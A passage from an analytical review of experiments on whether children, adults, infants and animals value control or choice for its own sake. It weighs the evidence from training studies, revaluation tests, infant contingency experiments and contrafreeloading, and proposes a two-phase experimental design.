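Drifke, Gifford and Tiger (2018), in *Shifting preferences for choice-making opportunities through histories of differential reinforcer quality*, had much more success. They paired either choosing or not choosing with better-liked food or larger amounts of it for five preschoolers. They then tested the children with equal outcomes, found consistent shifts in preference, and repeated the result. Drifke (2017), in *The Development of Preference for or Against Choice-making Opportunities*, also used faster delivery of the food and reports a change in preference at every attempt. Kim, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Choice versus no choice*,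 a review of this literature, include another experiment in which the speed of delivery shifted the preferences of two children, one of whom had preferred to choose and the other not to.

### Why the results with children differ

Small samples could explain part of the disagreement. If training in favour of choice works for three children in four, there is about a 24% chance that it will work for all the children in a study of five, and a 37% chance that it will work for three or fewer. Small samples could also explain some of the differences in preference before training. Penman (2016), in *Choosing Choice*, found that only one of five children preferred to choose at first. Even if two-thirds of children prefer to choose, a result that low would occur in about one in 20 such studies.

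Chance is unlikely to explain why training against choice failed, though. If the training worked for half of all children, the probability of it failing with all eight would be 1 in 256. Something about Ackerlund Brandt's procedure probably made the training less effective.

A likely reason is that the plates stood in full view behind the cards. During training, a child could see eight good treats behind one stack and two poor ones behind the other, so she could pick the better food without learning anything about the hands. When the plates became equal, she could also see that the old difference had gone. If she had learned to value the sight of the better plate, that would have no effect in a test without it.

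Further sessions with Larra and Cole fit this explanation. Ackerlund Brandt gave each of them five more sessions of training against choice, then one test with equal plates, and repeated this cycle five times. Larra picked the choosing option an average of 8.2 times per test, down from 13.1. But Larra's number rose with each test even though the training continued, and Cole's also tended to rise. Children who were getting better at telling tests from training would show a steady rise, which a cached value that fades between rounds of training would not produce.

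The timing of the tests matters too. Most children had many test sessions in a row, and at a learning rate of 0.1, the first session could erase more than half of what a child had learned in training. After training in favour of choice, Cate showed almost no change in the long test, but picked the choosing option 10 times out of 15 when Ackerlund Brandt put single tests between rounds of training. Valerie showed no preference for choosing even with this schedule.

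### How stable the preference is across studies

Kim and colleagues collected behaviour-analytic experiments published between 2000 and 2022 that compared choice with no choice. In the experiments that measured preference, 103 of 131 participants (79%) preferred to choose, 8 preferred not to and 20 had no preference.

The count includes 14 children twice: Ackerlund Brandt's 11 trained children, who were also among the original 30, and three from Tiger's study. Kim and colleagues also list all seven of Karsina's students as preferring choice, though the researchers had picked those students because they did not prefer it at the start. With the repeats removed and the seven students reclassified, 86 of 117 participants, or about 74%, preferred to choose. That is still a clear majority, but most of these studies were small, and the participants were not a random sample of any population.

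Kim and colleagues also report that the preference was not maintained over time in 14 of the 18 experiments where they could check (their table lists 15). The preference would fade like this if it reflected an outdated cached value, but in six of the 15 experiments in the table, researchers changed it on purpose, five times by altering the rewards and once by making choosing more work.

Some of the remaining cases don't involve fading either. Kim and colleagues counted a preference as maintained only if participants kept selecting choice without switching. They therefore classed Ackerlund Brandt's first study as one where the preference did not last, although 12 of the 30 children picked the choosing option more often throughout. Four others started out indifferent and, over several sessions with identical treats, came to prefer choosing. A fading value cannot explain a preference that grows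 while payoffs are equal, though these four may just have needed time to learn what the pointing hands meant.

Some children also kept preferring the choice option when it took more work. Tiger and his co-authors gradually increased the work that three children had to do after picking it, and the children still picked it over an easier option with the same food. Penman found the same in all three children she tested this way. So the preference can be strong, but we can't tell from effort alone whether its strength comes from a bonus or from past rewards.

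### What a trained preference reveals about the original one

These experiments show that rewards can create a preference for choosing and, in Drifke and her colleagues' work, reverse one. But rewards may not have created the preference that most children had when they arrived, since experience can also override unlearned preferences. Rats like sucrose without training, yet the rats in Adams's experiment stopped working for it after it had been paired with illness. Similarly, a child who avoids choosing after a week of bad treats might have an inborn liking for choice that the training has outweighed.

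Training changes e, the error in cached values, in the earlier formula for the premium (b + u + e). The size of the shift in the premium shows how easily e can change, and would be the same whether the bonus b was zero or large.

The final level of the preference is more informative, as it was for the two people who started at 0.2. Claire's results look like those of the person with a bonus, because she preferred choosing as strongly after training against it as before. But if she learned only about the plates, the training never changed her value for choosing, and an old cached value would have survived just as a bonus would. The evidence for a bonus would be stronger if a child first avoided choosing in tests with equal plates, then returned to her original preference as the tests continued.

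The cached-value explanation could still account for that result in one way. When an animal learns that a signal no longer brings food, the old learning often remains and can return later or in another place. The value a child has long placed on choosing could return in the same way once the training had worn off.

The speed of learning is another problem for the cached-value explanation. If a few sessions of unequal treats can shift a child's value for choosing, a few sessions of equal treats should erase the value she brought from home. If that value changes too slowly to be erased, the unequal treats should hardly have shifted it either. To explain both a quick shift from training and a lasting original preference, a supporter of caching has to assume at least two stored values, such as a fast-changing one for the cards on the table and a slow-changing one for choosing in general. That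 is plausible, since people learn about both particular situations and broad classes of them, but these experiments measured only the sum of the two values.

Some researchers have looked for the origin of the preference for choice in people who have had few chances to choose. Ackerlund Brandt cites a suggestion by Smith, Iwata and Shore (1995) that some adults with intellectual disabilities show no preference for choice because choosing has seldom brought them anything better. This fits the idea that the preference is learned, but these adults may differ from others in many ways, including how well they understand the task. Researchers can make a better comparison by raising some animals with control over their surroundings and others without it.

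### Whether a trained preference carries over to something new

Someone who has learned to value control should prefer it in more than one game. In all of these experiments, the researchers tested the preference with the same kind of task they had used for training. Lucy may have learned that choosing is good, or only that the hand pointing at her is good. Similarly, a student who keeps clicking the free-choice button may have learned only to value that button.

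To separate these possibilities, a researcher could train children to choose between treats, then test in another room, with different signals, whether they prefer choosing a song to being given one. If the training added value only to the hand, it should not affect this preference. The researcher would also need a comparison group who received equally good treats without choosing, in case good treats make children more willing to try anything.

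Psychologists who study mental effort have run a test of this kind. Most people avoid effort when they can, but Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness proposed that effort becomes rewarding in itself if rewards keep following it. In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay and colleagues (2022) rewarded some participants according to how hard they worked on a memory task. Their laboratory experiment had 121 participants and used cardiovascular measurements to estimate effort. Participants then chose the difficulty of maths problems, knowing they would no longer be rewarded for their performance. Those whose rewards had depended on effort tended to choose harder problems, and five online experiments with 1,457 people supported the result overall.

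The maths problems were a new task, so the participants cannot have been repeating a particular response that had been rewarded before. They also knew that the rewards had stopped, so a mistaken belief about rewards is a less likely explanation here than in the number game. The experiments are therefore better evidence than any of the training studies on choice that a general feature of behaviour can acquire value from past rewards.

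The effect may not be reliable, however. Lin, Westbrook and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort*, used a different method to reward people for taking on harder tasks. They found only limited evidence that people kept choosing harder versions of the same task once the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that they did so in an unrelated task. Transfer is also easier to detect with effort than with choice, because most people start out avoiding effort but already like to choose. An experiment on choice would do best to start with people who do not already prefer to choose, as Karsina and colleagues did, and then test them on a task they have never seen.

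## Changing what control is worth now

Retraining takes many sessions, and it changes people's beliefs about the odds as well as any value they have stored. A researcher can separate planning from caching more directly by changing what an outcome is worth and checking whether behaviour adjusts before the learner has any new experience of the action. Psychologists developed this method, called the revaluation test, with rats and food.

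### How the test works with food

Adams's experiment with rats and sucrose follows the standard design. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, devalues the food away from the lever, and then tests the rat's pressing without food. The experimenter can devalue the food by pairing it with illness or by letting the rat eat its fill. The test omits food because otherwise the rat would learn directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and a cached value would adjust too.

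*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) gives an example in which a rat presses a lever to release a food pellet and then collects it from a tray. The pellet is worth 1 at first, so pressing the lever is also worth 1. When the pellet's worth drops to 0, a planner follows the steps from lever to tray to food and values pressing the lever at 0. A cached value holds no record of the pellet, so it stays at 1 until the rat presses the lever and is disappointed.

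The rats in Adams's experiment seemed to move from planning to caching with long training, but not all behaviour changes this way. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Going to the tray, the last step before eating, also seems to stay sensitive, though there is less evidence for this. Damage to one part of the striatum keeps heavily trained rats sensitive, while damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive.

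Daw and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because the brain runs both methods and relies on whichever gives the more certain estimate of an action's value. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one new fact about an outcome immediately changes the value of every action that leads to that outcome. But each step of planning adds some error, so after a lot of practice at a simple task, the cached value becomes more reliable.

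It is hard to say which method this theory would predict for a preference for control. People have practised choosing all their lives, which favours caching, but their choices have involved countless different actions and outcomes, which favours planning.

### A test that repeats on every trial

Devaluing food gives one measurement per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that poses a similar problem in every round. Seventeen people played 201 rounds, each starting with a choice of two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen 30% of the time. On the second screen, people chose between two more options, whose chances of paying money drifted slowly throughout the game.

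Suppose the first character leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and the second character has the reverse odds. A player picks the first character, lands on the blue screen, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick the first character again, because that choice preceded the win. A planner instead raises the value of the blue screen and becomes more likely to switch to the second character, which leads there more often. If the win raises the value of the blue screen by 0.1, the planned value of the first character rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and that of the second by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

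People showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether they had reached the second screen by the common or the rare route. In a model that combined the two methods, the median person gave 61% of the weight to model-free values and the rest to planned ones. Prediction errors in the striatum reflected a similar mixture, with stronger signs of planning in people whose choices relied on it more. A striatal response to a cue that promises a choice could therefore come from planning as well as a cached value.

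*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015) combined a task of this kind with devaluation. In two experiments, people who planned more during learning were later more sensitive to devaluation, so the two tests seem to measure the same ability. The researchers found no separate relationship between model-free learning and sensitivity to devaluation. Someone who keeps working for a devalued outcome may therefore be a poor planner rather than someone with an especially strong habit.

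A version of the two-step task for control could put a free choice behind one screen and a forced choice behind the other. A player who reached the free choice by the rare route and then switched characters would be planning to reach it again. But she might want it for an intrinsic bonus, or because she had learned to value that situation.

### Changing rewards and changing where actions lead

An experimenter can also make an old preference wrong by changing what leads to what. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a task that compares this with changing the rewards. Suppose people learn that a picture of a cat leads to a lamp and then a boat, which is worth 10, and that a dog leads to a chair and then a kite, which is worth 1. They then see only the later parts of the sequences. In reward revaluation, the boat becomes worth 1 and the kite 10. In transition revaluation,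 the boat and kite keep their values, but the lamp now leads to the kite and the chair to the boat. Either way, people should now prefer the dog.

A planner would switch to the dog in both cases, and someone with only cached values would stay with the cat in both. A third kind of learner caches where each situation leads, but keeps the rewards separate. Researchers call this cache the successor representation. It gives the value of situation s as

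V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

where M(s, s′) is how often the learner expects to visit s′ after s, with later visits counting for less. If we ignore discounting, M(cat, boat) is 1. When the boat's reward drops to 1, the cat's value immediately drops to 1 too. But when the lamp starts leading to the kite, M(cat, boat) is still 1 because the learner has not gone through the whole sequence again. The boat still pays 10, so this learner wrongly sticks with the cat.

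Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which suggests that they partly cache where actions lead. Another possible reason is that people plan, but learn about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulates such a planner, which could also be slow to adjust when a familiar route starts leading somewhere else.

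If the outcomes become equally valuable, a person's choice still determines which one she gets, so she has control but no longer needs it. If her actions stop leading to different outcomes, she loses control, and an intrinsic bonus for it should disappear too. A test of whether people value control they don't need therefore has to change the rewards while leaving the link between actions and outcomes intact.

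### A proposed test in two phases

This proposed design applies the revaluation test to control. A gambler learns about two rooms, each with a green machine and a blue machine. Each machine gives a token of its own colour 80% of the time and the other colour 20% of the time. On each visit, a sign inside the room shows which colour is worth 1 that day, and the other is worth nothing. In one room she picks the machine and can win 0.8 on average, while in the other a computer picks at random and she wins 0.5 on average.

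Next, she takes tokens to a cashier elsewhere, who pays 0.5 for either colour and tells her that these prices are now permanent. She exchanges enough tokens to be sure of the new prices, but does not go back into either room. Her choice of machine would still affect which colour she gets (the instrumental divergence is still about 0.28 bits), but it would no longer affect how much she wins.

In the first phase of the test, she chooses between the two doors several times without going in. The experimenter tells her that one of these choices, picked at random, will count later, so she has a reason to take them seriously. In the second phase, she visits each room 100 times at the new prices, on the experimenter's schedule, and chooses between the doors again at intervals.

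The table shows how often different gamblers would pick the room with the choice if the error in their cached values halved every 20 visits. I calculated these rates with the softmax rule, setting λ to 0.2 and the bonus, where there is one, to 0.3.

| What drives the preference | After training | First phase, before any new visits | Second phase, after 100 visits to each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for money | 82% | 50% | 50% |
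| Cached value from winnings | 82% | 82% | 51% |
| Bonus, with planning | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Bonus, with cached values | 95% | 95% | 82% |

The first phase can show that someone is doing more than planning for money, but it cannot tell a cached value from a bonus. The gambler with only a cached value still expects 0.8 from the room with the choice and 0.5 from the other. The planner with a bonus expects 0.5 from each and adds 0.3 for getting to choose. Both value the room with the choice 0.3 more than the other, so both pick it 82% of the time.

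The planner with a bonus starts higher and then drops, but so would someone with no bonus who plans only part of the time. With the median weights from the two-step task, 61% of that person's cached gap, or 0.18, would remain after the visit to the cashier. They would then pick the room with the choice 71% of the time, as would a planner with a bonus of 0.18.

The second phase can separate them because the new payoffs gradually erase a cached value but leave the bonus unchanged. After 100 visits, only 1/32 of the cached gap is left, or about 0.01, while the bonus still adds 0.3. How quickly the gambler learned to prefer the room during training gives an estimate of how long this phase should last. People may unlearn more slowly than they learn, so it would be sensible to continue for longer than the estimate.

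Fixed prices also prevent amplified learning and the maximization bias from sustaining the premium. Every token now pays exactly 0.5, so the gambler has no lucky wins to overweight, and no differences between the machines' payouts can make one look better than it is.

Thinking could blur the line between the two phases, because a gambler who learns as in the DYNA design might lower the cached value of the room just by thinking about the cashier, without going back. Gershman and colleagues studied this by giving some people a demanding second task while they learned about new rewards, and giving others more practice or a rest before the test. DYNA predicts that the second task should hinder revaluation and that extra time should restore it, and their results fitted these predictions. In the proposed test, some gamblers could choose between the doors straight after a distracting task and others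 after a quiet break. If the premium were smaller after the break, with no new visits to the room, that would suggest that thinking had corrected a cached value.

A comparison group could go through the same training with a computer that always picks the machine matching the day's colour, so that choosing never earns more than letting the computer choose. The difference between the groups in the first phase would measure how much cached value the training created. Any premium that both groups kept throughout the second phase could be a bonus or a slow-changing value from before the experiment.

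In Munuera's experiment, the closest existing one on people, a computer swapped some of the images participants had chosen. The swaps weakened control itself, and participants experienced them directly. Other researchers have studied people's attachment to options and effects that are of no use to them, but without first changing what those options and effects were worth.

### Paying to keep options open

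In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested whether people would give up winnings to keep options they had little reason to use. Players of their computer game had 100 clicks to use in three rooms, each with its own door. Each click inside a room won a small random amount, but moving to another room used up a click and won nothing. For some players, the doors to the other two rooms shrank with every click and disappeared after 15 clicks without a visit. A single visit before then restored a door to full size.

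In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players switched rooms 16.7 times when doors could disappear and 7.5 times when the doors could not. The nine extra switches cost about 28 cents out of a possible $3. But players didn't know the odds, so they had some reason to keep a room available until they had learned more about it.

The second experiment tested this explanation with 105 people and 50 clicks. Some practised first, and others learned in advance that all three rooms had the same average payoff. Both groups switched less overall than other players, but the threat of losing a door affected them about as much. Players whose doors could disappear were also more likely to visit a room for a single click and go straight back, which uses three clicks to gain one more sample. However, players who knew the averages did not know which room's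 payoffs varied most, so those who liked or disliked risk still had something to learn.

In a third experiment, some players also paid 3 cents for each switch. They switched slightly less, but the effect of disappearing doors remained. Shin and Ariely list the average payoff in that experiment as 10 cents a click, in which case the fee raised the cost of switching from 10 cents to 13, rather than doubling it as they say. The result is therefore weaker evidence of willingness to pay than their description suggests.

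The fourth experiment comes closest to testing what people value about an option. Some players could bring back a door after it disappeared, for 0, 6 or 30 cents. When this was free, losing a door did not limit a player's later choices, so a desire for flexibility gave no reason to prevent the loss. Players who could bring doors back for free still switched 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 when doors never disappeared and 12.8 when they disappeared for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that people mainly disliked seeing options disappear.

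Flexibility may still explain part of the effect, because the difference between 10.4 and 12.8 was too imprecise to rule this out. A dislike of losing options is also different from a bonus for having them. It gives the gambler no reason to enter the room with the choice, and might put her off if she knew she would soon have to leave. The door game shows that people will pay to keep options of little use, but it is only limited evidence that having control is rewarding.

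### Preferring actions that have an effect

Other experiments remove money almost entirely and test whether people favour an action simply because it has an effect. In an experiment from Karsh's *How agency shapes behavior and performance* (2026), 55 students saw coloured circles and had to press one of two keys at random each time. With certain combinations of colour and key, the circle immediately flashed white. Students earned nothing for the flash, and favouring it went against the instruction to respond randomly, but they chose the keys that produced it 68% of the time.

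About half the students could later say which combinations had produced the flash. These students had chosen those combinations 78% of the time, compared with 56% for the other students. Knowing how to cause the flash was associated with a stronger preference for it, but the students who knew may have been the ones who had tried those combinations most often.

The students may just have liked seeing the flash, rather than controlling it. In Karsh's other experiments, combinations that had produced an immediate flash later led to faster and more accurate responses than combinations that had produced the same flash after 600 milliseconds. This fits the idea that the brain reinforces actions when their effects arrive as predicted. But most rewards work less well when they are late, so the result doesn't rule out that people simply liked the flash.

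Karsh also tested the 55 students after the flashes had stopped, this time asking them to press the key that matched an arrow. When the combination of colour and key used to produce a flash, the students responded in 591 milliseconds and were correct 87% of the time, compared with 594 milliseconds and 86% otherwise. The difference was small but statistically significant. It shows that flashes can influence responses even after they stop, as a cached value would, but Karsh attributes this influence to a stronger link between the colour and the key. Because the students were following arrows, the test did not measure whether they still preferred those keys.

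According to Karsh's review of earlier work, how fast people respond depends more on whether the response's effect appears promptly and in the expected place than on how much money the response earns. Which response people choose depends more on what they know about their control. Karsh and Eitam found in 2015 that people chose responses with an effect more often, even when the effect was irrelevant to the task and choosing this way hurt their performance.

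This complicates the use of devaluation. If money never made a response faster, making the money worthless should not slow the response, and the lack of a change would not be evidence of caching. An experimenter first has to show that the outcome mattered to the behaviour. In the proposed casino test, this means checking that the gambler's preference for the room with the choice grew when choosing began to earn more.

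### When a planner fails the test

A pure planner can fail to adjust, even though this failure is the usual sign of a cached value. Garrett, Allen and Daw (2022), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated planners that sort their experiences into separate situations, each with its own rules. If a planner assigns lever training to one situation and illness to another, it will not apply what it learned from the illness to the lever. It keeps pressing because it still predicts that the lever will bring good food.

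In these simulations, the false habits appeared after long training, as real ones do, and depended on cues from the surroundings. The simulated animals also passed the standard check, in which the experimenter offers the devalued food directly to see whether the animal still wants it. They rejected the food but kept working for it. Researchers usually take that combination as evidence of a habit.

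A gambler could make the same distinction by assuming that the cashier's prices apply only at the desk. The experimenter can reduce this risk by putting the same signs and colours at the desk as in the rooms, and by asking the gambler what a token from each room is now worth. But if the desk is too much like the rooms, dealing with the cashier may count as direct experience of them and change a cached value. Making the desk more like the rooms for some groups than for others would show how much the similarity matters.

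She might also understand the new prices but doubt that they are permanent. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the old daily prices will return, the room with the choice is worth an extra 0.15 to her. She would then pick it 68% of the time, just as if she had a bonus of 0.15. The doubt is reasonable because the casino has already changed its prices once. The experimenter could reduce it by guaranteeing the prices in writing and announcing that the next visit will be the last, and could also ask her what she expects. In the second phase, her doubt should weaken as the prices stay the same, though a very suspicious person might stay doubtful for a long time.

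Devaluation can also be too weak. A rat that has eaten its fill of pellets may still want a few more, and a gambler may prefer blue tokens even when both colours pay the same. She would then have a good reason to pick her own machine. The experimenter can check for this preference by letting her swap tokens freely. If she consistently trades green tokens for blue, the outcomes are not yet equal to her, and control is still somewhat useful.

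A third room would help detect the remaining failures. During training, a computer would make every decision there, and the room would give red tokens worth 0.8. The cashier would then make red tokens worthless. A gambler who kept going to that room would be failing to adjust to a simple change in reward, whatever she thought of control. If she stopped going there but still preferred the room with the choice, a weak devaluation or a misunderstanding about prices would be much less likely to explain her preference.

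## Testing infants and animals with little experience of control

Adults have been rewarded for their choices all their lives, so even a preference for control that lasts through a hundred visits to the casino could be an old cached value that changes slowly. Testing a learner with almost no history of rewarded action would avoid this problem. If it prefers control before control has had time to bring rewards, caching cannot be the whole explanation. The preference could then come from an intrinsic bonus or from a high inborn starting value.

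A learner with little experience of control is hard to find, even in the first week of life. At the learning rate in the earlier example of the child, twenty rewarded occasions build most of a cached value. A newborn who feeds eight times a day has had twenty feeds in two and a half days, and nearly 500 by two months. Every feed rewards sucking, and crying gets the baby fed or picked up.

Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026), in *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, cite experiments suggesting that even fetuses detect links between their movements and what follows. But a fetus is nourished whatever it does, so if newborns preferred control in their first hours, past rewards could hardly explain it.

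### Sounds and mobiles that respond

Newborns will change how they suck to hear a sound. *Mothers say "baby" and their newborns do not choose to listen* describes an experiment by DeCasper and Fifer in which babies altered their sucking to turn on a recording of their mother's voice, after spending at most 12 hours with her since birth. It also cites a study with yoked controls, babies who heard sounds that did not depend on their own sucking, which found that the link between sucking and sound was important in raising the rate of sucking.

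In *Contingencies of Stimulation*, DeCasper and Carstens (1981) gave newborns control over a recording of singing. The babies learned to turn it on by pausing longer between bursts of sucking, and they became upset when it later played regardless of their pauses. Other babies, who heard the uncontrolled singing first, had trouble learning to control it afterwards.

The singing continued after the babies lost control of it, so they were not upset about missing the music. The experiment is some of the best early evidence that control matters to infants. However, it relied on sucking, the action that milk had rewarded most since birth, and babies who lost control of the singing also lost the ability to predict it.

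In *Reactions to Response-Contingent Stimulation in Early Infancy*, Watson and Ramey (1972) gave eight-week-olds a mobile to watch at home for ten minutes a day for two weeks. Some babies could make the mobile turn by pressing their heads against a pillow. For others, it turned by itself or stayed still. Only the babies with control pressed more as the days went on, and their mothers reported a lot of smiling and cooing.

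The extra pressing is weak evidence that babies value control, because if a turning mobile is fun to watch, any learner that repeats rewarded actions will press more. *Infants and Mobiles* (Xu and Triesch, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of a "babybot" that received a reward whenever the mobile moved. The babybot came to favour the correct limb without representing cause and effect.

Xu and Triesch built a rival model that gets no reward for the mobile's movement and instead favours limbs that make a difference. It scores each action a by

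C(m|a) = W₂[p(m|a), p(m)]

where p(m) is the overall distribution of the mobile's movement, p(m|a) is its distribution when the baby takes that action, and W₂ measures how far apart the two distributions are. In their simulation, the mobile's movement averages 5 when the connected limb moves and 0 when it doesn't. If the limb moves half the time, moving it scores √(½ × 5²), or about 3.5, while moving a limb that has no effect scores 0. The score is a close relative of instrumental divergence, so this simulated baby in effect has an intrinsic bonus for control.

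Both simulated babies kick more when kicking moves the mobile, as real ones do. If kicking instead stopped a mobile that otherwise kept moving, the babybot would learn to keep still. Xu and Triesch's model detects its influence and keeps kicking, but they tested this reversed arrangement only in simulation. Testing it with real infants would help separate a liking for movement from a liking for control, provided that a still mobile is not more fun to watch.

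Young babies may not always know that they are in control, and a baby who kicks more without noticing that her kicks have an effect cannot be doing it because she likes being in control. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, found that many babies coordinating with a mobile alternated between moving and pausing, as if checking what each did. But Kelso, in *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, reports that one baby doubled her activity without any such sign of discovering her influence. *From movement to action* tested babies aged 3 to 4½ months and found that only some had a brain response suggesting surprise when their movements stopped working. Those babies also showed a clearer burst of movement in the limb that had been in control.

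### Anger and sadness when control ends

*Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants* (Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan, 1990) tested 80 infants, 20 each at two, four, six and eight months. For 48 of them, moving an arm turned on pictures and sound. The other 32 had no control over the show. The infants with control expressed more interest and joy while they were learning, and more anger when their movements no longer turned on the show. A companion paper on the same task, *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy* (Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis, 1990), reports that infants of all four ages pulled more once the show had stopped.

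Both groups lost the show, so its disappearance alone does not explain the difference in anger. But only the infants with control had an action that used to produce the show. Suppose one of them has learned that an arm pull is worth 0.5, all of it from the pleasure of the pictures. Her first pull after the show ends produces a prediction error of −0.5. An infant without control has not learned to value the pull, so she has no such error. The infant with control could therefore be angry about losing control even if she valued it only for the pictures.

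A more informative test keeps the event going and removes only the infant's influence over it. According to *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface* (Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler, 2026), infants aged four to six months show sad expressions when events they used to control start happening regardless of what they do, or depend on it only partly. *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* describes experiments in which babies aged six to 12 weeks interacted with their mothers over a video link. When researchers replayed a recording of the mother, the babies became confused and upset, although they could still see her face. They were happy to engage again when she came back live.

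These results are hard to explain by a liking for the pictures or the mother's face alone. They fit the idea that infants value control for itself, but by six weeks a responsive mother has also brought comfort hundreds of times, so a lack of response suggests that comfort is less likely. The replay also makes her harder to predict, because her smiles no longer follow the baby's own.

*Control, warning signals, and distress in infancy* (1980) separated control from predictability in an experiment with 66 12-month-olds. Some could turn on a slightly frightening toy themselves, while others got a signal before it started. Control made both boys and girls approach the toy more, and made boys less afraid. The signal did not increase approach in either sex, and it made girls more afraid. Predictability therefore does not fully explain the appeal of control at 12 months. In a second study, of 120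 infants, control increased touching at six months but did not reduce crying and fussing until 12 months. The late effect on crying might reflect a year of useful experience or a more mature brain.

### Newer tests with mixed results

Karasik and colleagues studied 26 three-month-olds in Tajikistan, where families use a cradle called a gahvora that binds a baby's limbs and torso. Babies of this age spend 18 to 22 hours a day in it. The researchers took each baby out and tied a ribbon from one ankle to a mobile. They compared the baby's kicking during three minutes before the ribbon could move the mobile, nine minutes while it could, and three minutes after they disconnected it. The babies came to kick more with the connected leg than with the other, and they fussed and cried much more once kicking no longer moved the mobile.

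Karasik and colleagues write that all the infants learned, but only 14 of the 26 reached the usual criterion of kicking 1.5 times as often as at the start, compared with the 80% to 90% they cite for North American samples. The fussing also came in the last three minutes of a long session, and there was no comparison group without a working mobile. Tiredness is a possible explanation, but not a very good one, because the fussing rose suddenly instead of building up.

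The study suggests that babies don't need months of free movement to learn that they can affect something and to mind when they can't. It does not show that they would mind if control had never brought them rewards. Mothers in Tajikistan respond to a baby's signals even in the cradle, so a baby with bound legs can still get a lot by crying. The babies were also calm in the cradle and did not seem to struggle. If a lack of control were unpleasant in itself, one might expect some protest, although swaddling is soothing and could hide the discomfort.

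In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) found weaker evidence that infants react to losing control. They gave 30 infants aged five to six months a toy monkey that repeated their sounds. The infants vocalised more and more while the toy worked. After the experimenter secretly switched it off, their vocalising seemed to rise and then fall, as if they were testing the toy, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

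That result may understate how much the infants minded. The researchers tested 55 infants but excluded 24 because fussing or crying ended the session early. They also left crying out of their count of sounds. An infant who started crying when the monkey went quiet would have dropped out of the analysis unless she had lasted at least a minute.

Even a clear burst of activity can be hard to interpret. In *Infants in Control*, Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) note that infants in one mobile study kicked more with both legs after the researchers disconnected the mobile, which looks more like frustration than a test of the lost connection. They built a stricter test for 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months. Each infant saw a picture with two objects. A plain cover then hid the picture, and the infant could uncover it bit by bit by looking at it. Infants looked more at the places where the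 objects were hidden. This is good evidence that they can direct their gaze to get what they want, but it does not show whether they would rather uncover a picture themselves than watch it appear.

### Raising animals with and without control

Researchers can raise animals with different amounts of control, whereas they cannot raise children without it. In *Control of Their Environment Reduces Emotionality in Rats* (Joffe, Rawson and Mulick, 1973), some rats grew up with levers that delivered food and water and changed the lighting. Other rats received the same food, water and lighting changes but could not influence them. Later, in an unfamiliar open space, the rats that had grown up with control explored more and defecated less, which researchers take as a sign of less fear.

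In *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) housed 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four from their second month. Two groups could operate devices to get food, water and treats. Two yoked groups had the same devices, but theirs did nothing. Whenever a monkey with control earned something, the yoked monkeys received it at the same moment. The fifth group grew up in an ordinary laboratory cage.

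In the second half of their first year, the monkeys with control were less afraid of a mechanical robot than the yoked monkeys and explored a playroom more. They coped better with separation from their companions only when they could do something about it. On most measures, the yoked monkeys did not differ from monkeys in ordinary cages. This suggests that having control helped, not that uncontrollable treats did harm, although Ly and colleagues cite the study as evidence that uncontrollable treats make monkeys more anxious.

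Twenty years later, Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, partly confirmed the benefit in 12 infant monkeys. Monkeys that had earned treats with a lever for 12 weeks were more active in a new place than yoked monkeys, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose less. These differences appeared when the monkeys were alone but not when they were in a group.

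All three experiments measured fear, exploration or coping. None measured a preference for control, because none let the animals choose between a place with control and a place without it. A monkey that has learned that its actions usually work has good reason to be bolder, whether or not it enjoys being in control. Ly and colleagues suggest that repeated experience of control in particular situations builds a general belief that one's actions matter. Such a belief would explain the boldness. It could also lead a monkey to seek control, but this would be a product of the monkey's history.

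The monkey studies were also small. Mineka and colleagues had eight monkeys in each condition, which gives only about a 46% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, even if every monkey counts as independent. But monkeys that live together influence each other, and some may have received most of their treats because a companion worked the device.

### Working for food that is free

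Many animals will work for food even when a dish of the same food is next to them. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading, and it can look like a preference for control. Glen Jensen made it well known with a 1963 experiment on rats. The behavior is far from universal. In one experiment listed in the Refinement Database, a collection of research summaries on laboratory animals, most rats preferred the free food.

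One rival explanation is conditioned reinforcement. Pressing a lever brings a click and the sight of a pellet dropping, both of which have preceded food many times. Food from the free dish comes without these signals. So a rat may press because it gets signals it has learned to like along with the pellet. This fits Jensen's finding that rats were more likely to press for food if pressing had brought them food more often in the past. An experimenter can test this explanation by adding the same click to the free food.

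Animals may instead work to stay informed. If the dish is empty tomorrow, an animal that has kept checking the lever will know whether it still delivers food. If this explanation is right, the animal should work less as the lever becomes more predictable, and less when it is too hungry to spend time collecting information. If conditioned reinforcement is the explanation, the animal should work more as rewarded presses accumulate, at least at first. Under either explanation, the animal need not value control for itself.

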